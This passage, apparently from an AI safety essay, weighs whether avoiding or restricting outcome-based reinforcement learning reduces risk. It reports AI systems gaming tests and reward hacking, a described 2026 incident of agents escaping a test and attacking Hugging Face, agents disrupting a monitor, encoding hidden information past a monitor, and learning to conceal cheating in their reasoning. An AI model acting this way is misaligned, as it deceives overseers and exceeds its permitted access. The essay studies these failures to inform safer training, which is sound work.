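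The figures also matter for estimates of the alignment tax. If a test counts successful cheating as success, an RL-trained model will seem better at the intended task than it is, and a developer will seem to lose more capability by avoiding RL.

Cheating had much more serious effects in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by METR, found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the behaviour as an extended form of reward hacking. According to *Reward Hacking in the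 Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reward hacking by large models is more than a collection of isolated bugs because the models can reason about how they are evaluated.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) provides the most direct link to RL. OpenAI re-examined an RL run that had contributed to the main model involved in the incident. It found that complex forms of cheating had become more common during the run and that training had then reinforced them. OpenAI says this "may have contributed" to what the agents did later. It also points to other causes. The agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible, and they took on goals from one another. OpenAI believes their unauthorised communication grew out of training in which it had wanted agents to work together.

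No outside investigator has confirmed OpenAI's account of the training. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the earlier incidents during training, which were outside the scope of their investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR now wants future investigators to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular RL runs. OpenAI took the connection seriously enough to delay some of its RL training after the incident.

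*The Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that pretraining teaches a model to predict text, while training it on tasks gives it goals based on success. That would explain why the agents kept working on the scorer. But people cheat in exams and write about it, so a model trained only to imitate human text could also learn to cheat. RL probably makes cheating more frequent and more inventive, but we can't tell by how much from the July incident alone.

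### Does cheating spread to other bad behaviour?

A model that cheats in programming tests is a nuisance, but it would be far more worrying if learning to cheat also made the model deceive its users or sabotage other work. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow bad habit to bad behaviour in general.

Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no misalignment in their models after RL. The models still gave acceptable answers to questions about their values and goals, and they scored close to zero on six tests for harmful behaviour, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. The only exception was Kimi, which sometimes disrupted a system meant to monitor it, but it had also done this before RL.

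Other experiments had different results. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid reported in 2025 that models that learned to reward hack in the company's real training tasks became strongly and consistently misaligned on all the researchers' tests. The UK's AI Security Institute then tried to reproduce this in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, using open models of up to 120 billion parameters and programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. The models learned to cheat reliably, but broader misalignment appeared only in some models and some runs, and misalignment scores were only about 4–12% in the clearest cases.

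In both studies that found broader misalignment, the researchers fine-tuned the models before RL on artificial documents that described the cheats. This imitation learning was meant to ensure that the models would find the cheats during RL. Yudelson and Ivanov, who skipped this step, suggest that the documents may also have taught the models to see reward hacking as one trait of a malicious character. A model that then learns to cheat might take on the character's other traits too.

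Other explanations are possible. Anthropic's tasks were probably more realistic, and Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that they may not have trained their models for long enough. The experiments leave little doubt that RL on tasks with loopholes can teach a model to use them. It is still uncertain whether RL alone makes the model worse in other ways.

### Misalignment from supervised training

Emergent misalignment was first reported in models trained without RL. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train models, including GPT-4o, to write code with security flaws without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the models also gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and said that AI should enslave humans. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions about 20% of the time. The effect disappeared when the training prompts asked for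 insecure code for a security class, which made writing it reasonable.

The result makes sense for a system that learns to imitate authors. Someone who secretly puts security flaws in other people's software is probably untrustworthy in other ways, so a model that learns to write like that person may behave like them elsewhere. Writing flawed code because someone explicitly asked for it implies nothing bad about the author.

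Yudelson and Ivanov repeated this kind of fine-tuning on Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B. Both became broadly misaligned, which had not happened when they were trained with RL on tasks with loopholes. The result shows that choosing supervised training is not enough to make a model safe. It does not show that supervised fine-tuning is generally more dangerous than RL, because the fine-tuning data consisted of bad behaviour, which a developer would normally try to remove.

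Reward hacking does not require RL either. In 2025, Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on simple conversations in which an assistant cheated at its tasks, most of which had nothing to do with computers. The models then cheated at new tasks, and some became misaligned in other ways. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that models learned exploits through RL, applied them to new tasks and could pass them on to other models. A developer who trains a model on the outputs of an RL-trained model may therefore teach it to cheat, unless someone recognises and removes the bad examples.

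Even careful filtering may not be enough, because a model can pass on traits through data that seem unrelated to them. Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this effect, which they call subliminal learning, in 2025. They gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on these lists also came to prefer owls. Misalignment spread in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations.

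A simplified version of their mathematical argument explains how this can happen. Suppose the teacher and student both start with weights $\theta_0$, and a small amount of training changes the teacher's weights by $\Delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the network's outputs on the student's training examples respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs on those examples then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The product of this change with $\Delta$ shows whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

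$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^{2} \ge 0$$

The result can't be negative, whatever the examples are about. When the student learns to imitate the teacher's numbers, it also moves towards the weights that made the teacher like owls. The argument depends on both models starting with the same weights, and Cloud and colleagues found that the effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Distilling another company's model should therefore carry less of this risk, but a developer should expect it when distilling one of its own RL-trained models into a copy of the same base model.

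Training on preferences has a different weakness. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that DPO and similar offline methods can over-optimise, much as RLHF can. As training moved the model further from its starting point, its answers first improved and then got worse, sometimes before the model had seen all the data once. These methods have no separate reward model to exploit, but they still use a limited set of human choices as a stand-in for what people want. Training can keep improving the fit to those choices after the answers have started to get worse.

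### Predicting a dangerous author

A model that predicts well could also be dangerous because of what it predicts. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger, Adam Jermyn and colleagues consider a model that predicts text accurately and has no goals of its own. Someone who wants to solve a difficult problem might give the model the beginning of a paper that claims to solve it. The model's prediction of the rest depends on who or what probably wrote the paper.

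Suppose AI systems write 1% of the papers in a field, and one in 100 of their papers contains a result of a certain difficulty. For human researchers, the figure is one in 100,000. Given a paper with such a result, the probability that an AI wrote it is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.01}{0.01 \times 0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.00001} \approx 91\%$$

An accurate predictor would therefore mostly write what an AI would have written. If it predicts that such AIs would be misaligned, the paper may contain what a misaligned AI would put in it, such as a hidden flaw or an attempt to manipulate the reader. Asking for a more impressive result makes an AI author more likely.

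The writer Gwern Branwen makes a related argument, in which an imitator comes to believe that it is a character in a story about an AI takeover and acts out the ending. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so a faithful imitation of the story would not contain a plan that works. Their reply is convincing if humans wrote all of the model's training text, but less so if the training data include many answers from powerful AI systems, or if the prompt implies that no human could have written what follows.

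Hubinger and colleagues suggest reducing the danger by asking a model only for work that people could plausibly have produced. That would keep its output close to the level of its human demonstrators.

### Which risks avoiding RL removes

The safety benefit depends on what replaces outcome-based RL. The table compares imitating human-written text, distilling from an RL-trained model, and training offline on attempts that a program has marked right or wrong.

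| Risk | Imitating people | Imitating an RL-trained model | Offline training on checked attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated trial and reward lead the model to new cheats | Removed | Removed for the student, but it may copy the teacher's cheats | Reduced, since the model can learn only from cheats already in the data |
| Narrow bad examples cause broad misalignment | Remains | Remains | Remains |
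| The model picks up hidden traits | Removed if no AI wrote any of the data | Remains, mainly if both models share a base model | Possible if a related model wrote the attempts |
| The model predicts a dangerous author | Remains | Remains, and the data contain more AI text | Remains |

Of the reasons to avoid RL, only the one in the first row has direct experimental support. The more important hope, that an imitator would not pursue its own goals at humanity's expense, rests on arguments by Cohen and Hutter and by Byrnes. Both sets of arguments apply best to a model that stays close to human behaviour. The further developers push a model beyond its demonstrators by sharpening its outputs, adding search or copying stronger AI systems, the less protection they can expect from avoiding RL.

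A fair test would compare two equally capable models, one trained with outcome-based RL and one without, on the same tasks with the same opportunities to cheat. Without such a comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the bad behaviour of today's leading models comes from RL and how much from greater ability, since a weak model may behave well because it can't find a loophole. METR also warns that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could mean that future models have learned to hide it. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because the cheating suggests that OpenAI would also notice more serious misalignment.

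## Can RL be restricted rather than avoided?

A developer can keep RL but limit what it rewards. An overseer can score the model's steps instead of the result, and copies of the model can help the overseer judge. The training method can stop later rewards from reinforcing earlier actions. The developer can also reserve outcome rewards for tasks that a program can check reliably. Each restriction gives up some capability for a particular safety benefit.

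### Scoring steps instead of results

Process-based supervision rests on the familiar idea that people often trust a result because of how it was produced. Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), in Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, give the example of the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected it to work because its plan and parts were well understood, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed.

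Ought, a research lab, wanted AI systems to work in the same way. They would break a long task into short ones that a person can understand, and learn each from human demonstrations or feedback. To find out whether iron supplements help someone, for example, a system might clarify the question, search for studies, discard the unsuitable or biased ones and summarise the rest. An overseer can judge each step without knowing whether the supplements help.

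Stuhlmüller and Byun expect two benefits. AI could help with long-range forecasting and policy, where outcomes arrive too late to train on, and a model could not game an outcome measure that isn't used in training. They also admit that a developer can almost always improve a system on any single measure by training the whole system on the final result. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way had already replaced more structured ones.

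Early experiments in mathematics were encouraging. In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of feedback on school word problems. Scoring only final answers produced about as many correct answers as scoring steps, with much less human labelling. But getting correct reasoning as well required step scores or a reward model that approximated them. Their best method reduced the share of wrong answers from the previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%, and the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%.

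A year later, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder competition problems. People labelled about 800,000 solution steps, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the labels. A version of GPT-4 then wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked one. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) called this a "negative alignment tax, at least in the math domain", because the method it considered safer also performed better.

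That phrase overstates what the experiment tested. OpenAI used both reward models to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so the experiment did not compare two kinds of RL. Outcomes also influenced the step labels, because OpenAI deliberately showed its labellers solutions that looked convincing but ended in a wrong answer.

Reasoning models then succeeded with much simpler scores. DeepSeek tried step-level reward models while developing R1 and gave three reasons for dropping them. General reasoning is hard to divide into distinct steps. Judging whether a step is right is also hard, because human labelling does not scale and automatic labelling may not be good enough. And a learned judge makes reward hacking likely, so the developer has to keep retraining it. Even at only 50 steps per attempt, judging all of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would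 have meant labelling 265 million steps, over 300 times as many as Lightman and colleagues collected.

Long reasoning also contains useful mistakes. A model may try an approach, detect that it fails and switch to a better one. A judge that marks every step right or wrong will penalise the failed approach, whereas an outcome score reinforces the whole search if it succeeds.

### Stopping rewards from reaching earlier steps

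Scoring each step does not remove the incentive to cheat if the developer then uses ordinary RL. It still credits each action for every reward that follows, so a model can learn to take a harmless-looking step that makes a later score easier to get. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method from Google DeepMind, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", that does not credit actions for later rewards.

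In situation $s_i$, ordinary RL favours the action $a$ that maximises

$$r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

which is the reward now plus the expected rewards at all later steps up to the last one, $T$, with the discount factor $\gamma$ as before. MONA favours the action that maximises

$$r^{I}(s_i,a) + r^{A}(s_i,a)$$

where $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The sum over later rewards has gone, which makes the training short-sighted. All the foresight comes from the overseer, who can spend as long as necessary on the estimate and even commission a research project, but must not base it on what actually happens after the action.

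Farquhar and colleagues tested this on loan decisions. A language model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, and a second model penalised any hint of nationality in the rewritten text. The first model then accepted or rejected the application using only the rewritten text. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

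With ordinary RL, the model learned to pass on the applicant's nationality by encoding it in the summary. When an application described a Welsh woman, the summary said she had a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English" and nothing else, the summary said her expenses left very little disposable income. The monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report that this model scored almost perfectly, which it could do only by using nationality.

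The MONA model reached about 70%, the best score possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions. Both models received the same rewards. The only difference was that in MONA, the reward for the decision did not reinforce how the model had written the summary. The MONA model's training reward was about 30 percentage points lower, but none of that gap came from lower ability at the intended task.

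A longer test used a small grid in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when a box goes in, but an agent that first blocks the camera can push in two. Each box adds 1 point and each move subtracts 0.01. If the intended route takes 10 moves and the cheat takes 30, the agent scores 0.9 by the intended route and 1.7 by cheating, so ordinary RL rewards cheating. Under MONA, the move that blocks the camera gets no credit for the second box, and the overseer doesn't approve of it.

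*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from data that Google DeepMind released. The agent trained with ordinary RL cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time, while the agent trained with MONA never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. However, the overseer was ideal, because the researchers calculated its approval from the behaviour they wanted.

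Heath then replaced it with an overseer that had learned from examples to distinguish intended behaviour from cheating. The best agent still never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most configurations only once. An agent that usually fails has little chance to cheat, so the result doesn't yet show whether a realistic overseer can make MONA both safe and useful.

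MONA also does not prevent cheating that fits into a single step. In a programming test, the model sometimes wrote code with a separate case for each expected answer. A chatbot flattering its users is another example. Farquhar and colleagues consider these cheats easier to detect and less dangerous than multi-step plans.

### What the overseer cannot foresee

In theory, MONA can do better than imitation. Suppose the overseer's approval equals the reward that a given expert, $\pi$, would go on to earn after the action. MONA then chooses

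$$\pi_{\text{MONA}}(s) = \arg\max_a Q_\pi(s,a)$$

where $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the total reward from taking action $a$ and letting the expert continue. The expert's own choice is always among the options, so the agent does at least as well as the expert in every situation. Farquhar and colleagues prove this and describe MONA as one step of improvement over the expert, where imitation makes none. But the guarantee requires the correct value of $Q_\pi$, and a real overseer has to estimate it.

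A MONA agent could still become superhuman by working faster than people, or by finding plans that a person can recognise as good but would not have thought of. But it would miss strategies whose value nobody can see in advance. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only later how good it was. An overseer who shared their first impression would have disapproved, and training would have made similar moves rarer.

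In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023), Byrnes expects this kind of restriction to sacrifice much more than an occasional brilliant move. In the plan Byrnes analyses, the AI thinks in isolation, then proposes a step. An auditor sometimes scores the proposal before anyone carries it out, and the score changes only the thinking that led to that proposal. A participant in the discussion of Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's post later confirmed that this was the same idea as MONA.

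Byrnes illustrates how strange this incentive is by imagining an employee who believes that the world will end just before each email goes out, and that the boss will then judge whether sending it seemed like a good idea. The employee doesn't care whether anyone reads the email or whether the project succeeds.

Suppose such an AI is designing an aircraft and proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. The auditor would need to know a lot about the design so far to tell whether the question is important. The auditor would have to pick this proposal out from thousands or even a million similar ones that would not help, not just confirm that it is reasonable. Byrnes thinks this could require repeating much of the project.

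Information gathering is even harder to judge. If the AI asks to buy a \$225 laser safety standard because it is unsure about a rule, the auditor can't tell whether it is really unsure. Training would reward requests that look useful to the auditor, which may not be the ones that resolve the AI's confusion. Much of any difficult project is finding things out, so Byrnes expects the alignment tax to be very large for AI powerful enough to transform the economy, and "potentially infinite" if such an AI could not achieve anything significant.

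He says that the tax might have been zero or negative for the systems of 2023, and that his argument assumes future AI will learn mainly by a kind of RL that resembles learning in the human brain, which may not describe language models. He also worries that his objections have good answers he hasn't found.

Some answers came in the discussion of Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's post. An overseer can read the task's history and, in ordinary computer use, could safely see the immediate effect of a click. If the agent opens the wrong page on a restaurant's website, the overseer can approve going back, so the agent would be inefficient but not useless. This works well for booking a table, but it hardly helps with the aircraft, where the auditor would need to understand months of work.

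The developer can also relax the rules for approval. The table lists the main options from safest to least safe, as Farquhar and colleagues judge them.

| How the overseer scores a step | Plans the agent can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help the overseer finish the task | Those the overseer could complete | Most restrictive |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent continues | Those the overseer can understand | Misses good plans that look bad |
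| Asks a prediction market or research team | Those the experts can understand | Experts may predict a high reward without mentioning that it comes from cheating |
| Finishes the task personally and checks the result | Those that work when the overseer takes over | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a cheat |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Almost anything that works there | Loses most of MONA's protection |
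| Lets the agent finish in the real world | Anything ordinary RL would find | Is ordinary RL |

In the loan experiment, the protection disappeared when approval for a summary came from letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision and checking the result. The agent again learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone. Letting the overseer see results therefore brings back the cheating, though it could also bring back moves like AlphaGo's.

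Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face eighteen months later, so that advice may already be out of date.

### Training the model to match an assisted person

If the overseer's judgement sets the limit, a developer can try to improve that judgement. Paul Christiano proposed a method called amplification, which uses the model itself to do this. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, giving these to copies of the model and combining the answers. Together, the person and the copies can do more than either could alone. The developer trains the model to match them, gives the person copies of the improved model and repeats the process.

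AlphaGo Zero improved similarly, by learning to copy its own slower and stronger search. But the results of games corrected its search, whereas in amplification the only correction comes from the person. In 2018 Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tested amplification on five algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a program in place of the person. The model learned to solve them almost as well as one trained on the correct answers. Those problems divide neatly into parts, but many real problems may not.

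There are two ways to train the model. Write $H^M$ for the person assisted by copies of the current model $M$, and $q$ for a question. Imitative amplification minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim H^M(q)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a\mid q)\big]$$

which is the cross-entropy loss, with the assisted person as demonstrator. Approval-based amplification maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim \pi_\theta(q)}\big[v(q,a)\big]$$

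where $v(q,a)$ is the score that the assisted person gives to the model's own answer. Imitative amplification counts as RL-free, because the model never receives a reward for its attempts. Approval-based amplification is RL without outcomes, much like MONA with a better-informed overseer.

Suppose the assisted person can write a sound argument on 30% of research questions and admits failure on the rest. A perfect imitator of that person will do the same. If the person can also recognise a sound argument written by someone else, training for approval could raise the success rate far above 30%. Judging an argument is often easier than producing one, and one participant in the discussion of MONA described this as the main benefit of RL.

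But suppose the person also approves of a certain kind of flawed argument that they would never write themselves. It earns the same score as a sound one, so training will favour it if it is easier to produce. According to Evan Hubinger's 2020 comparison of eleven safety proposals, training for approval should produce a more capable model than imitation, but unlike imitation, it also rewards the model for finding answers that the person wrongly accepts.

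When a model can't fully copy the assisted person, imitation doesn't teach it which of its errors matter most. Errors can also accumulate as the person splits questions into sub-questions. Splitting each question into ten, over three levels, produces 1,000 questions at the bottom. If each answer independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. The person can reduce this problem by asking the same question in several ways, but only if the copies of the model make different mistakes.

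Cohen and Hutter's safety argument for imitation is also weaker here, because records of human behavior contain little evidence of how a person would act if thousands of copies of an advanced AI advised them.

Approval-based amplification could instead use the copies as critics. One commenter on Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's post suggested that two copies could debate which of two steps was better until a human judge reached a decision. The judge would prefer several understandable steps to one correct leap that nobody could follow. This should make the model's work easier to check, but it would sacrifice some of the leaps that might make a superhuman system valuable.

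### Using RL only where a program can check the answer

A developer can also keep ordinary outcome rewards but restrict them to certain tasks. The model would learn its values from pretraining and supervised examples, and the developer would use RL only to improve skills such as formal proof. In a language like Lean, a program checks that every line of a proof follows from the rules, so an invalid proof earns no reward unless the checker has a bug. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, trained by RL to write such proofs, solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

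A sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs, but the statement being proved may not mean what its author intended. If someone leaves out a condition when translating a conjecture into Lean, the model may be rewarded for proving something trivial. Ordinary software tests provide much less protection, because wrong code can pass them.

The developer must also limit what the model can do. A system that can only submit text to a proof checker must write a proof to earn a reward. An agent with a computer and a network connection might attack the checker or look for the answer elsewhere, so an accurate scorer is not enough to prevent incidents like the attack on Hugging Face.

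How much developers give up by restricting RL to checkable tasks depends on how well the skills learned there transfer to other work. In Karan and Du's comparison, RL on mathematics alone made a model much better at programming, but sampling from the base model at a low temperature achieved nearly as much without RL. Farquhar and colleagues accept that restricting agents to well-understood environments works for games and structured tasks, but point out that companies want general-purpose agents. RL on proofs gives a model no practice at negotiating a contract or running a laboratory.

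Even RL on safe tasks might damage the values a model has already learned. The evidence described earlier is mixed, since learning to cheat made Anthropic's models broadly misaligned but not Yudelson and Ivanov's. Anthropic also found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the wider misalignment, even though the model still cheated. A model's values may therefore depend on how it interprets the behaviour that earns rewards. Proofs should be relatively safe, because a model that writes a valid proof has done nothing wrong.

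Cameron Tice and colleagues reported in 2026 that adding documents about well-behaved AI to the pretraining text of a 6.9-billion-parameter model reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. The effect weakened during later training but did not disappear. This is good evidence that pretraining can influence a model's values, but the later training did not include a large run of outcome-based RL, so it is still unknown whether the effect would survive one.

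One way to protect those values is to penalise the model for drifting from its starting point, as RLHF usually does. Farquhar and colleagues object that the penalty measures how much the model's outputs have changed, not how dangerous the changes are. A harmless new style of proof might change the outputs a lot, while a rare harmful action might hardly change them.

The ratio of imitation to RL may matter too. Byrnes's 2023 essay considers an AI trained almost entirely by imitation, with only a tiny fraction of RL. If such an AI could transform the economy, he would mostly accept that it would plan only in the ways people typically do and would not try to overthrow humanity. But he doubts that so little RL would be enough to make an AI that capable.

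### Bengio's Scientist AI

In 2025, Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, including Michael Cohen, proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories that might explain the data. Another would use those theories to estimate the probability of different answers to a question, taking into account how uncertain the theories are.

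An ordinary language model predicts what someone would write. Scientist AI is meant instead to treat a written claim as evidence that someone made it, and then estimate whether the claim is true. This could avoid the danger of predicting a manipulative author, since its answers would not depend on who seemed likely to be writing.

People could use Scientist AI for research or as a check on other AI agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the estimate was too high. The limit would have to be very strict. If it were set at a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm, an agent that took a million actions could cause up to 100 serious harms on average, even if every estimate was correct.

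A non-agentic system is not necessarily RL-free. Generative flow networks, a training method developed by Bengio's group, sample explanations with probabilities proportional to a reward instead of looking only for the highest-scoring one. The method is mathematically close to forms of RL that encourage exploration. The safety argument depends on what the system does with its predictions, and on whether the reward measures only how well an explanation fits the evidence.

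The drawback is that someone else has to act on Scientist AI's answers. A company could ask it which of a million plans would probably earn the most money, then automatically carry out the best one. The combined system would be an agent that searches for results, with the risks that Byrnes describes. If people review every plan instead, the system will be slower than an agent that acts on its own.

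In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit with about \$30 million in funding, to develop the idea. By early 2026 it had set out the design and some of the supporting theory but had not released a full-scale system that could be compared with a frontier model.

### Does scoring the reasoning make it less trustworthy?

Process-based supervision for language models often means scoring the chain of thought, which could make the reasoning less useful for detecting bad behaviour because the model has an incentive to write reasoning that looks good. A model scored only on its final answer has no such incentive and may write in its reasoning that it plans to cheat, as GPT-OSS did in Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment.

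Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this concern in 2025. They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks and penalised it whenever a second model found signs in its chain of thought that it intended to cheat. The penalty reduced cheating at first, but the model eventually learned to cheat without mentioning it. Baker and colleagues therefore advised developers not to train directly against such monitors, so that the model's reasoning stays readable, even if the model behaves less well as a result.

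The loan experiment may not show the same thing. The model learned to hide nationality from a monitor whose score was part of its reward. But in one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the score, so that it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and ordinary RL still produced the hidden code. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before RL, so the penalty may not have caused the concealment.

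Leaving the reasoning unscored has problems too. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained small models with RLVR and measured whether the reasoning affected the answer. They cut the reasoning off after each token $k$ and made the model answer at once. If $p_k$ is the probability it then gives to its eventual answer, and $p_T$ is the probability after all $T$ tokens, the causal importance of the reasoning is

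$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

where JS (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how different the two probabilities are. If the model has settled on its answer before it starts reasoning, every $p_k$ is close to $p_T$ and the result is close to 0.

They also tested whether the reasoning contained enough information to support the answer. They removed the answer from the text and had GPT-4o-mini predict it from the reasoning, once with the original question and once without. The reasoning counted as sufficient if both predictions agreed.

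During RL on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, causal importance fell on 19 of 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On a task of rearranging a grid of numbers, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had found in 2025 that outcome-based RL at first made models more likely to admit which hints they had used, but the improvement soon levelled off.

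Yu and colleagues' result refutes the idea that outcome rewards are enough to produce reasoning that matters, but it doesn't show that developers should score the reasoning instead. On tasks where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well, so the written reasoning contributed little. On the other tasks, reasoning improved accuracy by an average of 18 percentage points. A monitor is most useful on tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning, and the experiment is less concerning for those tasks. However, the models were far smaller than frontier systems and may have needed written reasoning for different tasks than frontier systems do.

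Developers might avoid part of the conflict by scoring an AI's proposed actions and not its reasoning. In the plan Byrnes analysed, an auditor judges the proposal, and the AI's thinking beforehand is unconstrained. But training then shapes that thinking to produce proposals the auditor will approve. It doesn't directly reward the model for disguising its thoughts, nor does it reward keeping them understandable.

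One of the two ways Yu and colleagues found to improve the reasoning was to add a reward for causal importance or sufficiency, which improved both measures without reducing accuracy. The gains in sufficiency remained when they removed restatements of the question from the reasoning, so the model had not just learned to repeat it. Baker and colleagues warned about this kind of reward for reasoning, but this one rewarded useful content and did not penalise bad intentions. The model also had nothing to hide in these tasks, so the experiment does not show what would happen if cheating earned more reward.

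The other method was to fine-tune the model on a few worked examples before RL. On eight tasks where the reasoning had become almost irrelevant, 64 examples raised sufficiency from below 0.1 to about 0.65 by the end of RL, and accuracy rose as well. This puts no pressure on the reasoning during RL, so it doesn't give the model an incentive to disguise it. But the examples came from OpenAI's o3-mini, which had itself learned to reason through RL.

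## Could a developer afford to do without outcome-based RL?

Restricting RL reduces capability somewhat, and giving up outcome-based RL altogether would reduce it more. A developer considering this step would need to know how far it would fall behind its rivals and what it would lose as a result.

### How many months behind?

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic chat model from June 2024 that was not a reasoning model, scored 130.0. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 on its full release that December. The best score on the index later rose by about 15 points a year, so the gap is worth

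$$\frac{142.7 - 130.0}{15} \approx 0.85 \text{ years}$$

or about ten months.

The two models also came from different companies, had different base models and appeared six months apart, so RL may not account for the whole gap. If other improvements would have added 7.5 points a year, half the later pace, they would explain 3.75 points of the gap and leave about 9, or seven months of progress at the later pace. On the other hand, developers already used RL to train chat models in 2024, so a model trained without any might have scored below 130. Developers can now use distillation to recover much of the gap by training a model to imitate a reasoning model, as long as someone else keeps training new reasoning models.

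The estimate also assumes that both developers improve equally fast from then on. If the one without RL gained 7.5 points a year and its rival gained 15, the gap would grow from 12.7 points to 27.7 in two years. The slower developer would then be where its rival had been 22 months earlier.

Comparing models from the same company removes some of these problems. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which reports how well the company's base models predict text. It uses log-perplexity, another name for cross-entropy loss. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, a loss of 0.91 means that GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability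 of about 40%.

GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 and had a similar loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. If so, a developer that had kept its 2023 post-training would have been nearly three years behind by the end of 2025. That overestimates the lag from avoiding RL, because post-training also includes supervised fine-tuning, and GPT-5.2 could spend longer on each answer.

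The figures may also understate improvements in pretraining. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published losses may not be adjusted for this. Loss is an average per token, so it rises if a new tokenizer divides the same text into fewer tokens, each harder to predict. With 10% fewer tokens, a model no better than GPT-4 at predicting the whole text would have a loss of 1.01 (0.91/0.9) instead of GPT-4's 0.91. A later model that still scored 0.91 would have improved by about 10%. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

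GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 are a better pair to compare. They also had similar losses, and both came after the change of tokenizer. GPT-4.5, from 2025, was a very large model without reasoning training, while GPT-5.5 is a later reasoning model. The gap between their scores on a capability index would be a fairer measure of what post-training added, although it would still include the effects of better supervised data and longer answers.

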